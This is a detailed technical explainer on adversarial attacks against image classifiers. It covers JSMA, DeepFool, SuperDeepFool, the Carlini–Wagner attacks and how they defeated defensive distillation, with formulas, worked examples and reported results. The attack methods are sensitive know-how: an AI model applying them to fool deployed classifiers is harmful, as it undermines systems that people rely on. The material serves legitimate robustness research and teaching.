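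The hardest target classes to reach were 1 and 7, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy, as one might expect of an attack that only adds ink. When Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on a blank image, the pixels it switched on formed recognisable digits for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5.

The changes are visible as isolated bright specks on a dark background. The sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in these adversarial examples than in unaltered digits. But online participants still correctly named about 90% of digits in which JSMA had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels (112 pixels, the most the cap allows), compared with 95.3% of unaltered digits. Accuracy fell to 71% when more pixels were changed.

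Papernot and colleagues also proposed a robustness measure that does not require a complete attack. The "adversarial distance" from an image to class t is 1 minus the share of features with a saliency above zero before the image is changed, and a network's robustness is the smallest such distance over all images and targets. Averaged over each pair of classes, this distance roughly matched how hard it was for JSMA to turn one digit into the other. However, it depends only on the signs of α and β, not on the image's distance from the boundary. A linear classifier has the same Jacobian everywhere, so for a given target every input would get the same adversarial distance, even inputs very close to the boundary.

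### How much JSMA depends on its settings

Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, compared versions of JSMA on undefended networks, counting only the easiest target for each image. On MNIST, the version based on probabilities changed an average of 17.9 pixels, and the version based on logits changed 52.0. Both fooled the network on every digit. Papernot and colleagues had reported that logits worked better, though on a different network. In Wiyatno and Xu's tests, whether JSMA could break defensive distillation, a training method meant to resist attacks, also depended on the version used.

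A flaw that Combey and colleagues found in the saliency map may explain much of the difference. When JSMA uses logits, β counts every wrong class equally, including classes whose probability is already close to zero and can't fall much further. Take a model that gives the original class a probability of 0.50, the target 0.49 and a third class 0.01. Suppose that raising a certain pixel increases their logits at rates of 3, 1 and −5. Then α = 1 and β = 3 − 5 = −2, so the pixel qualifies. But the log of the target's probability changes at a rate of

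0.51 × 1 − 0.50 × 3 − 0.01 × (−5) = −0.94

so raising the pixel makes the target less likely. Combey and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each wrong class's derivative by its probability, and their version was faster and changed fewer pixels on average. Derivatives of probabilities already include a similar weighting, because softmax puts it there.

Wiyatno and Xu's variant, Maximal JSMA, considers every class and can raise or lower each pair of pixels. On the same MNIST network, it needed to change an average of only 14.1 pixels. Using the original JSMA's count as the network's ℓ0 distance would overstate that distance by at least a quarter.

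Step size determines the kind of adversarial image JSMA produces. In their tests on another MNIST network, Maximal JSMA changed 14.9 pixels with full-size steps, and the average ℓ2 size was 3.04. With θ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 on the change to any pixel, it changed 31.5 pixels, but the ℓ2 size fell to 1.71. The first setting is therefore better under ℓ0 and the second under ℓ2. Carlini and Wagner note that the ℓ0 count also needs a definition for colour images. JSMA counts each colour channel separately, so changing all three channels of one pixel adds 3 to the total.

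JSMA probably ends closer to the boundary on a real digit than in the three-feature example, because no pair of pixels accounts for as much of the effect. Wiyatno and Xu measured the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is higher when the model is less certain. It averaged 0.79 on MNIST for the version of JSMA based on probabilities. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, an exact tie between two classes would give 0.69, so the typical digit was still near the boundary when JSMA stopped.

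### DeepFool's projection

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set out to measure how far images are from the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, and the shortest path runs parallel to w. The smallest perturbation r has that length and direction, and it projects x onto the boundary:

r = −(f(x)/‖w‖₂²)·w

In the three-feature example, this brings the score to exactly 0. DeepFool then multiplies the whole perturbation by 1 + η to push the image across the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set η to 0.02. The final score is −0.028, compared with −1.0 for JSMA, and the wrong class has a probability of about 0.51.

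A neural network's score is not linear, so DeepFool approximates it linearly at the current point, using the gradient in place of w. It projects the point onto the boundary of this approximation, recomputes the gradient there, and repeats until the predicted class changes. The final perturbation is the sum of the steps, multiplied by 1.02. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough.

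### Choosing among several classes

With more than two classes, there is a boundary between the original class c and each of the others. DeepFool computes the gap in logits and the difference in gradients for every other class k:

gₖ = zₖ − z_c

wₖ = ∇zₖ − ∇z_c

If the logits were linear, the distance to the boundary with class k would be |gₖ|/‖wₖ‖₂. DeepFool selects the class l for which this distance is smallest and takes the step

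r = (|gₗ|/‖wₗ‖₂²)·wₗ

The class with the second-highest logit isn't always the nearest. Suppose class A's logit is 1 below the original class's, with ‖w_A‖₂ = 0.5, and class B's is 3 below, with ‖w_B‖₂ = 5. Class A is then 1/0.5 = 2 units away and class B is 3/5 = 0.6 units away, so DeepFool moves toward B, even though the model gives A a higher probability.

DeepFool makes this choice again at every step, and the attacker cannot control it. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software package of attacks, lists DeepFool as untargeted only. The package lets users limit the number of classes that DeepFool tests. This saves computation on ImageNet, where checking all 1,000 classes takes 1,000 gradients per step.

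DeepFool handles other norms by changing only the projection. Under ℓ∞, the step becomes (|gₗ|/‖wₗ‖₁)·sign(wₗ), which changes every pixel by the same amount. With two classes, the first step is the same as an FGSM step, except that DeepFool calculates ε from the image's estimated distance to the boundary instead of having the attacker choose it in advance.

### Why DeepFool misses the nearest point

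DeepFool's steps shrink as the gap in logits shrinks, and the attack stops at the first wrong answer, so its adversarial examples usually lie just past some part of the decision boundary. That part is not guaranteed to be the nearest, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the algorithm as greedy. Each step takes the shortest path from the current point, but the perturbation is measured from the original image, so several short steps in different directions can add up to a longer perturbation than necessary. With two classes, DeepFool is a form of Newton's method, a standard procedure for finding a point where a function equals zero. Newton's method does not always find the zero closest to its starting point.

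The parabola x₂ = x₁² shows both kinds of error in a single step. At the input (0.1, 2), the score x₂ − x₁² is 1.99 and its gradient is (−0.2, 1). DeepFool moves to about (0.48, 0.09), where the score is −0.15, and stops because the answer has changed. The step crosses the boundary 94% of the way along, so it overshoots even before DeepFool adds its extra 2%. The direction is a bigger problem, since the final perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 1.99 but the nearest point on the parabola is only 1.23 away.

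Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured both errors on CIFAR-10 networks. They took DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 images on a ResNet-18 image classifier and gradually shrank them. The share that still fooled the network dropped sharply only at about 90% of the original length. Had the perturbations ended at the boundary, most would have stopped working after the slightest reduction.

To check the direction, they computed the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and a line perpendicular to the boundary, which is 1 for the smallest perturbation. DeepFool averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small older network, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18, or an angle of about 82 degrees. DeepFool seems to have been much closer to optimal on the simpler networks of its time than on later ones.

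Their SuperDeepFool reduces this error by adding a projection step. When DeepFool reaches a misclassified point, SuperDeepFool computes the gradient there and projects the total perturbation from the original image onto it. In the parabola example, one projection moves the endpoint to (1.24, 0.82), which is still misclassified but only 1.64 from the input. On ResNet-18, SuperDeepFool raised the average cosine to 0.72.

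DeepFool's error can also distort comparisons between models. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier and a version trained on adversarial examples. The median ℓ2 distance rose from 0.31 for the ordinary network to 1.36 for the adversarially trained one under DeepFool, and from 0.09 to 0.80 under SuperDeepFool. Adversarial training therefore appears to make the network about four times as robust when measured with DeepFool, but almost nine times when measured with SuperDeepFool. The estimates differ because DeepFool exaggerated both distances, the ordinary network's proportionally more.

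### Average distance as a robustness measure

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool to give each network a single robustness score. For every test image, they divided the ℓ2 size of the perturbation by the ℓ2 size of the image itself, and then took the average:

ρ = average of ‖r(x)‖₂/‖x‖₂

A score of 0.02 means the average perturbation has 2% of the image's norm. Unlike robust accuracy, ρ doesn't require choosing a perturbation budget, but it reduces the robustness curve to one number, so it can't show how many images are easy to attack. It also measures the distance to a change in the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. CaffeNet, one of the ImageNet networks in the experiment, misclassified 42.6% of unaltered images, and all of these counted toward its robustness score.

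Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated the same ratio for FGSM, using the smallest ε that fooled each network on 90% of images, and for L-BFGS, the slow attack of Szegedy and colleagues:

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Network in Network (NIN), CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
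| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – |

DeepFool found the smallest perturbations on every network. FGSM's were roughly four or five times as large on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 13 and 25 times as large on the two ImageNet networks. On LeNet, FGSM's average perturbation had as large a norm as the digit image. DeepFool took four to ten times as long to run as FGSM, but was at least 30 times faster than L-BFGS.

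The table measures perturbations in ℓ2, which puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it limits their ℓ∞ size. Under ℓ∞, FGSM's perturbations on the four smaller networks were only two to three times as large as DeepFool's. The choice of attack also changes how the networks rank. FGSM makes GoogLeNet look about a third more robust than CaffeNet, while DeepFool makes it look about 30% less robust. DeepFool's ranking is more credible because its distances are much closer to the minimum, but they are also upper bounds, so the true minimum distances could give a different order.

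### Training on DeepFool and FGSM examples

The choice of attack also affected what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded about adversarial training. They trained three copies of each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs: one on only DeepFool examples, one on only FGSM examples, and one on the original images. They then measured every copy's robustness with DeepFool.

Training on DeepFool examples increased robustness by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on NIN. Training on FGSM examples reduced robustness in some cases and made every network less accurate on unaltered images. NIN's test error was 21.2% after training on FGSM examples, 11.2% after training on DeepFool examples, and 11.5% after training on the original images. Someone who tried only FGSM could have concluded that training on adversarial examples was harmful.

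Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large. To test this, they trained networks on DeepFool perturbations multiplied by 2 and by 3, and larger perturbations produced less robust networks. In one example, magnifying the perturbation made an MNIST 1 look like a real 7. A network trained to keep calling such an image a 1 is learning a wrong answer. This explanation fits the results well, but magnified DeepFool perturbations still differ from FGSM's in direction, so size may not be the only cause.

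FGSM training is not always harmful. Goodfellow and colleagues had used it to reduce MNIST test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, but they trained with a modified loss, while this experiment used only adversarial examples.

In a second experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained NIN on FGSM examples at a lower learning rate and tracked its robustness using both DeepFool and FGSM. The DeepFool measurements showed that the network became less robust after the first pass and then improved. The FGSM measurements did not show the initial decline and overstated the later improvement.

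The first experiment used DeepFool to test networks that had been trained on DeepFool examples, so the networks may partly have learned to make that attack less effective. A fairer test uses several attacks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did this for a CIFAR-10 network trained on SuperDeepFool examples, comparing it with one trained on examples from DDN, another minimum-norm attack. The SuperDeepFool network had the larger median distance under four of the five attacks they tried. Under ALMA, for example, its median was 1.06, compared with 0.71 for the DDN network. Under the fifth attack, FMN, both networks had a median of 1.43.

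The two attacks from 2015 differ in almost every part of their design:

| | JSMA | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | ℓ0 | ℓ2, with versions for other norms |
| Target | A class chosen by the attacker | Any wrong class, with the nearest estimated boundary chosen at each step |
| Stopping rule | The model gives the target class, or the attack reaches its cap or runs out of pixels | The model's answer changes, or the attack reaches a maximum number of steps |
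| Cost | The full Jacobian and a search over all pixel pairs at each step; under a second per MNIST digit | One gradient per class at each step, usually for fewer than three steps; 0.05 to 1.1 seconds per image |
| Typical output | A few dozen pixels at their maximum value, visible as specks | Faint changes across the whole image, ending just past a nearby boundary |

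## The Carlini–Wagner attack (2016–2017)

The Carlini–Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack with versions for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner used it to test defensive distillation, a training method that had appeared to stop JSMA and FGSM almost completely. Their attack found an adversarial example for every image they tried.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress models, by training a small network to reproduce the probabilities of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defence. It adds a constant T, called the temperature, to the softmax:

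pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together. Logits of 5, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 at T = 1, but 0.38, 0.33 and 0.30 at T = 20.

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image. A badly written 7, for example, might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1. The defender then trains a second network at the same temperature to reproduce these probabilities instead of the plain labels, and sets the temperature back to 1 for deployment. Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to make the network less overconfident and its output smoother around each image.

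They ran JSMA on 100 images per dataset, aiming each at all nine wrong classes:

| Training | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported a similar effect with FGSM on MNIST. The attack's success rate at ε = 0.3 fell from 88.03% to under 1.5% at T = 100.

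Papernot and colleagues also reported that the average share of features an attacker had to change on MNIST rose from 1.55% to about 14%. But JSMA was limited to changing 112 features, or 14.29%, so the higher figure probably reflects that limit more than the distance to the decision boundary. The researchers acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but argued that distillation would not start an arms race because existing attacks were approximately optimal for any model and it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence.

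### How large logits hide the gradient

Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the size of the logits. Training at T = 100 divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits roughly 100 times larger. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. When T returns to 1, the logits are no longer divided, and softmax gives almost all the probability to one class.

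The three-feature classifier's score, f = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.9, equals 1.4 at the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.5). The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −(1 − p_y)·w, where p_y is the probability of the correct class and w = (4, −2, 1). At this input, p_y is 0.80, so the gradient is (−0.79, +0.40, −0.20).

Multiplying the whole score by 100, as distillation roughly does, raises it to 140. Then 1 − p_y drops to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and the largest entry of the gradient is about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹. The 32-bit numbers that most networks use cannot represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. FGSM takes the sign of zero and returns the original image. But the decision boundary is still 0.2 away under ℓ∞, because the score and its slope have grown by the same factor.

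Papernot and colleagues had seen these tiny gradients and interpreted them as a sign of robustness. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images after distillation, compared with 8 before. They had also derived that a higher temperature makes the derivatives of the probabilities smaller. However, that derivation holds the logits fixed, and training at a high temperature makes the logits grow.

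Both versions of JSMA failed against distilled networks. Papernot and colleagues had used the version based on probabilities, whose derivatives also vanish. The version based on logits avoids this problem, but larger logits make it give even more weight to classes with negligible probability.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed that a small change to JSMA was enough to make it work on distilled networks. They divided the logits by T before computing the probabilities from which JSMA takes its derivatives, and slightly changed how it scored pixels. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of images on a distilled MNIST network, changing an average of 36.4 pixels. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels.

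The same division did not make FGSM work against distillation, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reported that a targeted gradient-sign attack gets past distillation, so FGSM's failure may depend on the attack's setup.

### The logit-difference loss and the constant c

The ℓ2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for an image x′ that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class t:

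minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′) over images x′ with pixel values from 0 to 1

This resembles the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, except that c now multiplies the term for the class instead of the distance. A larger c therefore puts more weight on reaching class t. The other change is the loss. In place of cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner used the difference between logits:

f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, 0)

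This loss is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, or zero once the target is ahead. Because it does not use a softmax, large logits do not make the gradient vanish. Once x′ has reached class t, the loss stays at zero, so only the distance term pulls on x′, moving it back towards the original image until it meets the decision boundary.

For the three-feature classifier, the loss equals the score f until the score reaches 0. If c is below 0.133, the distance term keeps the attack from reaching the boundary. For every larger c, the solution is the nearest boundary point, with the perturbation (−0.267, +0.133, −0.067) and an ℓ2 size of 0.31. With cross-entropy, only c = 0.267 gives that point. At c = 1 the perturbation's size is 0.55, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the wrong class becomes more probable.

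On a neural network, the choice of c matters even when the objective uses the logit difference. If c is too large, the first steps move towards class t with almost no constraint on distance, which can lead the search to a suboptimal solution. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but found larger perturbations.

The attack therefore uses a modified binary search to find the smallest c that works. When comparing losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps for each, which takes 200,000 gradient computations per image and target. The smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best c's distance in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. No single value would suit a whole dataset. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues,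 2018) found that the best c for MNIST digits ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

### Valid pixels and the Adam optimiser

Every pixel value has to stay between 0 and 1. The obvious approach is to clip values after each step, but this can confuse an optimiser that has momentum, meaning that each step also depends on earlier ones. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel in terms of a new variable u:

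x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel is valid for any value of u. For example, u = 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5 and u = 2 gives 0.98. The attack searches over u with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each variable using recent gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took longer.

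The attack then rounds the result to a real image with 256 brightness levels per pixel. Rounding rarely affected FGSM at ε = 0.1, but Carlini–Wagner perturbations can be so small that rounding undoes some of their effect. If the rounded image is no longer adversarial, the attack changes one pixel value at a time until it is adversarial again.

### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

Gradient descent cannot minimise ℓ0 directly, because the number of changed pixels jumps from one whole number to the next. The ℓ0 version therefore runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. After each run, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of the loss to estimate how much that pixel contributed. It restores the least useful pixel to its original value, bars it from changing again, and starts the next run from the previous solution. The attack stops when changing the remaining pixels is not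 enough to reach the target.

In the three-feature example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ contribute 1.07, 0.27 and 0.07 to the fall in the score. The attack removes x₃ and then x₂ from the set of features it can change, and ends by lowering x₁ by 0.35. JSMA, which starts with an empty set of pixels and adds to it, lowered the same feature by 0.6. Both perturbations have an ℓ0 size of 1, but the Carlini–Wagner perturbation stops at the decision boundary.

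The ℓ∞ norm causes a different difficulty because it depends only on the pixel that has changed most. Gradient descent reduces the change to that pixel while the change to another grows to replace it, and the search swings back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold τ, which starts at 1. Each time the attack brings all the changes below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and tries again. It stops when it can't meet the threshold.

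### Comparison with FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool

Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 images from each of three datasets. DeepFool can't target a chosen class, so the fairest comparison with it uses the easiest wrong class for each image. The table gives average distances, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%. BIM is the iterative version of FGSM.

| Attack | MNIST, easiest class | CIFAR-10, easiest class | ImageNet, untargeted | MNIST, random class | CIFAR-10, random class | ImageNet, random class |
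|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ℓ0** | | | | | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 8.5 | 5.9 | 48 | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| JSMA, logits | 20 | 20 | (0%) | 56 | 58 | (0%) |
| JSMA, probabilities | 17 | 25 | (0%) | 45 | 110 | (0%) |
| **ℓ2** | | | | | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 | – | – | – |
| **ℓ∞** | | | | | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
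| FGSM | 0.22 | 0.015 (99%) | 0.004 | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| BIM | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |

The Carlini–Wagner attacks improve most on earlier attacks under ℓ0 and ℓ2. JSMA changed two to eight times as many pixels as their ℓ0 attack, and DeepFool's perturbations were about 1.6 times as large as those of their ℓ2 attack on MNIST and five times as large on CIFAR-10. JSMA's search over pairs of pixels is too slow for ImageNet, so Carlini and Wagner counted it as failing every time on that dataset.

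Under ℓ∞, the comparison with BIM is much closer, and BIM did slightly better on CIFAR-10 when targeting the easiest class. FGSM's averages include only its successes, so they leave out the hardest images. They also come from a version of the attack that favors FGSM, because it searched for the smallest successful ε for each image.

The choice of attack also changed what the adversarial examples looked like. Starting from a blank image, JSMA produced recognisable digits for some target classes, but none of the images from Carlini and Wagner's attacks looked like digits. The network classified these much fainter patterns as the target digits. JSMA's recognisable shapes came partly from how it chooses pixels, so they don't show that the network had learned the shapes of those digits.

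### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks at T = 100, the temperature that had worked best against JSMA. The earlier attacks all failed on these networks, and all three versions of the new attack succeeded on every image. With random target classes, the average distances were:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
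|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no robustness. That fits most of the table, but the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances on CIFAR-10 rose by about 80%. Distillation may have moved the boundary slightly further away, or the attack may have found worse solutions, since its distances are only upper bounds on the minimum. In either case, an ℓ2 distance of 0.60 is still small, and far smaller than you would expect from the fall in JSMA's success rate from 88% to 5%.

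Varying the distillation temperature on MNIST gives the clearest evidence that the apparent robustness came from the attacks used to measure it. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as T rose from 1 to 100, which matched what Papernot and colleagues had reported. But the average distance to the adversarial examples found by the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack hardly changed (the correlation between temperature and distance was −0.05).

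Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers can evade the original defence. They attributed this partly to gradient masking, in which a defence destroys the gradients that attacks rely on without reducing the model's errors. Later researchers found the same problem in many other defences.

### How much came from the loss and how much from the search

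The attack introduced a new loss and also ran for much longer than its predecessors, so comparing it with FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool can't show how much each change contributed. Carlini and Wagner's experiment with different losses isolates the effect of the loss, because every loss got the same 200,000 steps. On MNIST with random targets, the average ℓ2 distance was 3.47 for the new logit-difference loss and 4.35 for cross-entropy, and both always succeeded. The new loss therefore made perturbations about 20% smaller on an ordinary network. Only the ratio is useful here, because both distances are about twice those in the main results.

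Three losses that used probabilities directly did much worse, reaching the target in only 44% to 55% of attempts. Their gradients are tiny near the original image, so the search only moves when c is very large, and that c is then far too large near the boundary. For one of these losses, the average c was about a million. Using the tanh variable instead of clipping after each step made almost no difference. With the logit-difference loss, clipping gave an average distance of 3.41.

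The loss function mattered far more than the search method on distilled networks. L-BFGS fails with its usual cross-entropy loss, but Carlini and Wagner found that it works with their loss, or with cross-entropy if the attacker first divides the logits by T. Extra steps would not have helped the original cross-entropy attack, because a zero gradient gives no direction to follow.

Taking several steps instead of one makes an attack succeed much more often on ordinary networks. Single-step FGSM and its iterative version, BIM, both use the sign of the cross-entropy gradient, but FGSM reached a random target class for 42% of MNIST digits and BIM for all of them. The Carlini–Wagner attack lowered the average ℓ∞ distance only from BIM's 0.19 to 0.16.

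Rony and colleagues designed a faster attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), which uses cross-entropy and has no constant c. It keeps the image at a set ℓ2 distance from the original, shortening that distance slightly if the image is already adversarial and lengthening it otherwise. It also rescales the gradient to a fixed length at every step, so the gradient's size doesn't affect how far the image moves. With around 100 steps, DDN found perturbations comparable in size to those of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet photographs without a target class took DDN less than 10 minutes, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours.

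Sheatsley and colleagues later swapped the components of well-known attacks to see which ones helped. The tanh variable was worse in all 86 comparisons with a statistically significant result, while Adam did better than any other optimiser. Among 472 significant comparisons of losses, 18% favoured the Carlini–Wagner loss and 34% favoured cross-entropy. The tests covered untargeted attacks on seven datasets, four of them unrelated to images, and many also took computing time into account. The results suggest that the logit difference is not the best loss in general, but they don't contradict the result on distilled networks.

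### The confidence parameter κ

The full version of the loss has one more setting, κ, which makes the attack continue past the boundary:

f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ)

The loss now stops falling only when the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that at κ = 0, a slight further change to the image may undo the misclassification. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 when measuring distance, where the aim is to get as close to the boundary as possible.

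In the three-feature example, the attack brings the score to 0 with κ = 0 and to −0.7 with κ = 0.7. The total drop in score rises from 1.4 to 2.1, so the perturbation grows by half, to (−0.4, +0.2, −0.1). Its ℓ2 size rises from 0.31 to 0.46, and the probability of the wrong class rises from 0.5 to 0.67. FGSM at ε = 0.3 reached the same score of −0.7 with a perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.52. Because the Carlini–Wagner attack can return a point at the boundary or deep in the adversarial region depending on κ, a description of its adversarial examples is incomplete without that value.

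κ is a difference between logits, so it does not correspond to a fixed distance, and the same κ can produce very different images on two networks. If the classifier's score is multiplied by 100, κ = 0.7 moves the input only about 0.0015 past the boundary, compared with 0.15 in the original example.

To study how κ affects transfer, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, made adversarial examples on one, and tested them on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, reaching nearly 100%. When the second network was distilled, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40.

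Transferring high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network gave Carlini and Wagner a second way to break distillation, without using the distilled network's gradients. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence should attack it directly with a strong attack and check that such examples do not transfer to it. A low transfer rate at κ = 0 is weak evidence of whether two networks share weaknesses, because the examples may lie too close to the first network's decision boundary to transfer.

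A higher κ doesn't help the attacker against every defence. Papernot and McDaniel trained a revised distilled network that could assign suspicious images to an extra "outlier" class. The Carlini–Wagner attack could still succeed against this network in one range of κ, from 2 to 2.5, which a test at a single value of κ could have missed.

### Cost and local minima

Carlini and Wagner estimated that their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though no attack took more than a few minutes on one image. An attacker with a single target can wait that long, but the delay is a bigger problem for someone measuring a whole test set. It also makes the attacks impractical for adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples at every training step. Running fewer optimization steps or trying fewer values of c saves time, but the reported distances may then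 grow even though the model is the same.

Even the full search can settle in a local minimum, so it doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner suggested restarting it from several random points near the original image, but random starts helped little in later tests against an exact solver. In those tests, Carlini and colleagues also found that if the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly for others too. On an adversarially trained version of the network, the nearest adversarial examples for one image of a 9 were 21% to 47% closer than those the attack had found. In the most extreme cases, the attack's first steps had led away from the nearest adversarial example for most targets.

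Averages can hide these errors, but they can also make them matter less when comparing models. In 35 cases, the solver found the true minimum ℓ∞ distance on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network. Across these cases, adversarial training raised the attack's average distance from 0.042 to 0.18 and the true average from 0.039 to 0.165. Both averages rose a little over fourfold. The increases were similar because the attack overestimated the distances on the two networks by similar proportions. This is reassuring for comparisons between models, but these networks were very small, and the attack's errors may not cancel out as well on larger ones.

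## Measuring the shape of the adversarial region (2017–2018)

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that adversarial examples fill broad regions, but their evidence for any one image came from points along a single straight line. In 2017 and 2018, several groups ran attacks and studied the resulting examples to measure how many directions these regions extend in, how far they lie from real data and how many dimensions they have. Some of their results describe the regions, but others changed with the attack or stopping rule used to generate the examples.

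### Counting perpendicular directions

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for many perturbations of the same image that each fool the model and are all at right angles to one another. Requiring right angles rules out slight variations on a single perturbation.

Their most successful method, the gradient aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS), treats the loss as linear near the image. Let g be the input gradient, and suppose the loss has to rise by γ before the model makes an error. A perturbation r with an ℓ2 size of at most ε is then large enough if g·r ≥ γ. The greatest possible number of perpendicular perturbations that meet this condition is

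k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d), where α = γ/(ε‖g‖₂)

Here d is the number of features, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and α is the smallest allowed cosine of the angle between a perturbation and the gradient. The paper prints the fraction for α upside down.

The limit follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared length of g is at least the sum of the squares of its components along any k perpendicular directions. Each component must be at least α‖g‖₂, so kα² cannot exceed 1. GAAS reaches the limit by choosing k perpendicular directions that all make the same angle with the gradient, an angle whose cosine is 1/√k.

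Since γ/‖g‖₂ is also the linear estimate of the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, k is roughly the square of the ratio of the budget to that distance. For the three-feature classifier, f = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.9, the boundary is 0.306 from the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.5). If we ignore the limits on feature values, k is 1 at ε = 0.4, 2 at ε = 0.5 and 3 at ε = 0.6. So k depends on the budget as well as the classifier, and with many features, doubling the budget roughly quadruples k.

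Tramèr and colleagues allowed large perturbations on MNIST, with ε = 5. The ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average of only 1.36 to reach the easiest wrong class on another MNIST network. On a fully connected network, GAAS found an average of 44.28 directions per digit, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable digits. An average of 24.87 of these also fooled a second, deeper network, which gives the paper's figure of about 25 transferable dimensions. Random perturbations of size 5 from the space that the directions span fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The misclassified points therefore seem to fill the space between the directions instead of lying only along each one.

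The numbers were much lower for two convolutional networks, the type usually used for images. On average, GAAS found 15.18 directions on the first network, and only 2.24 of them transferred to the second.

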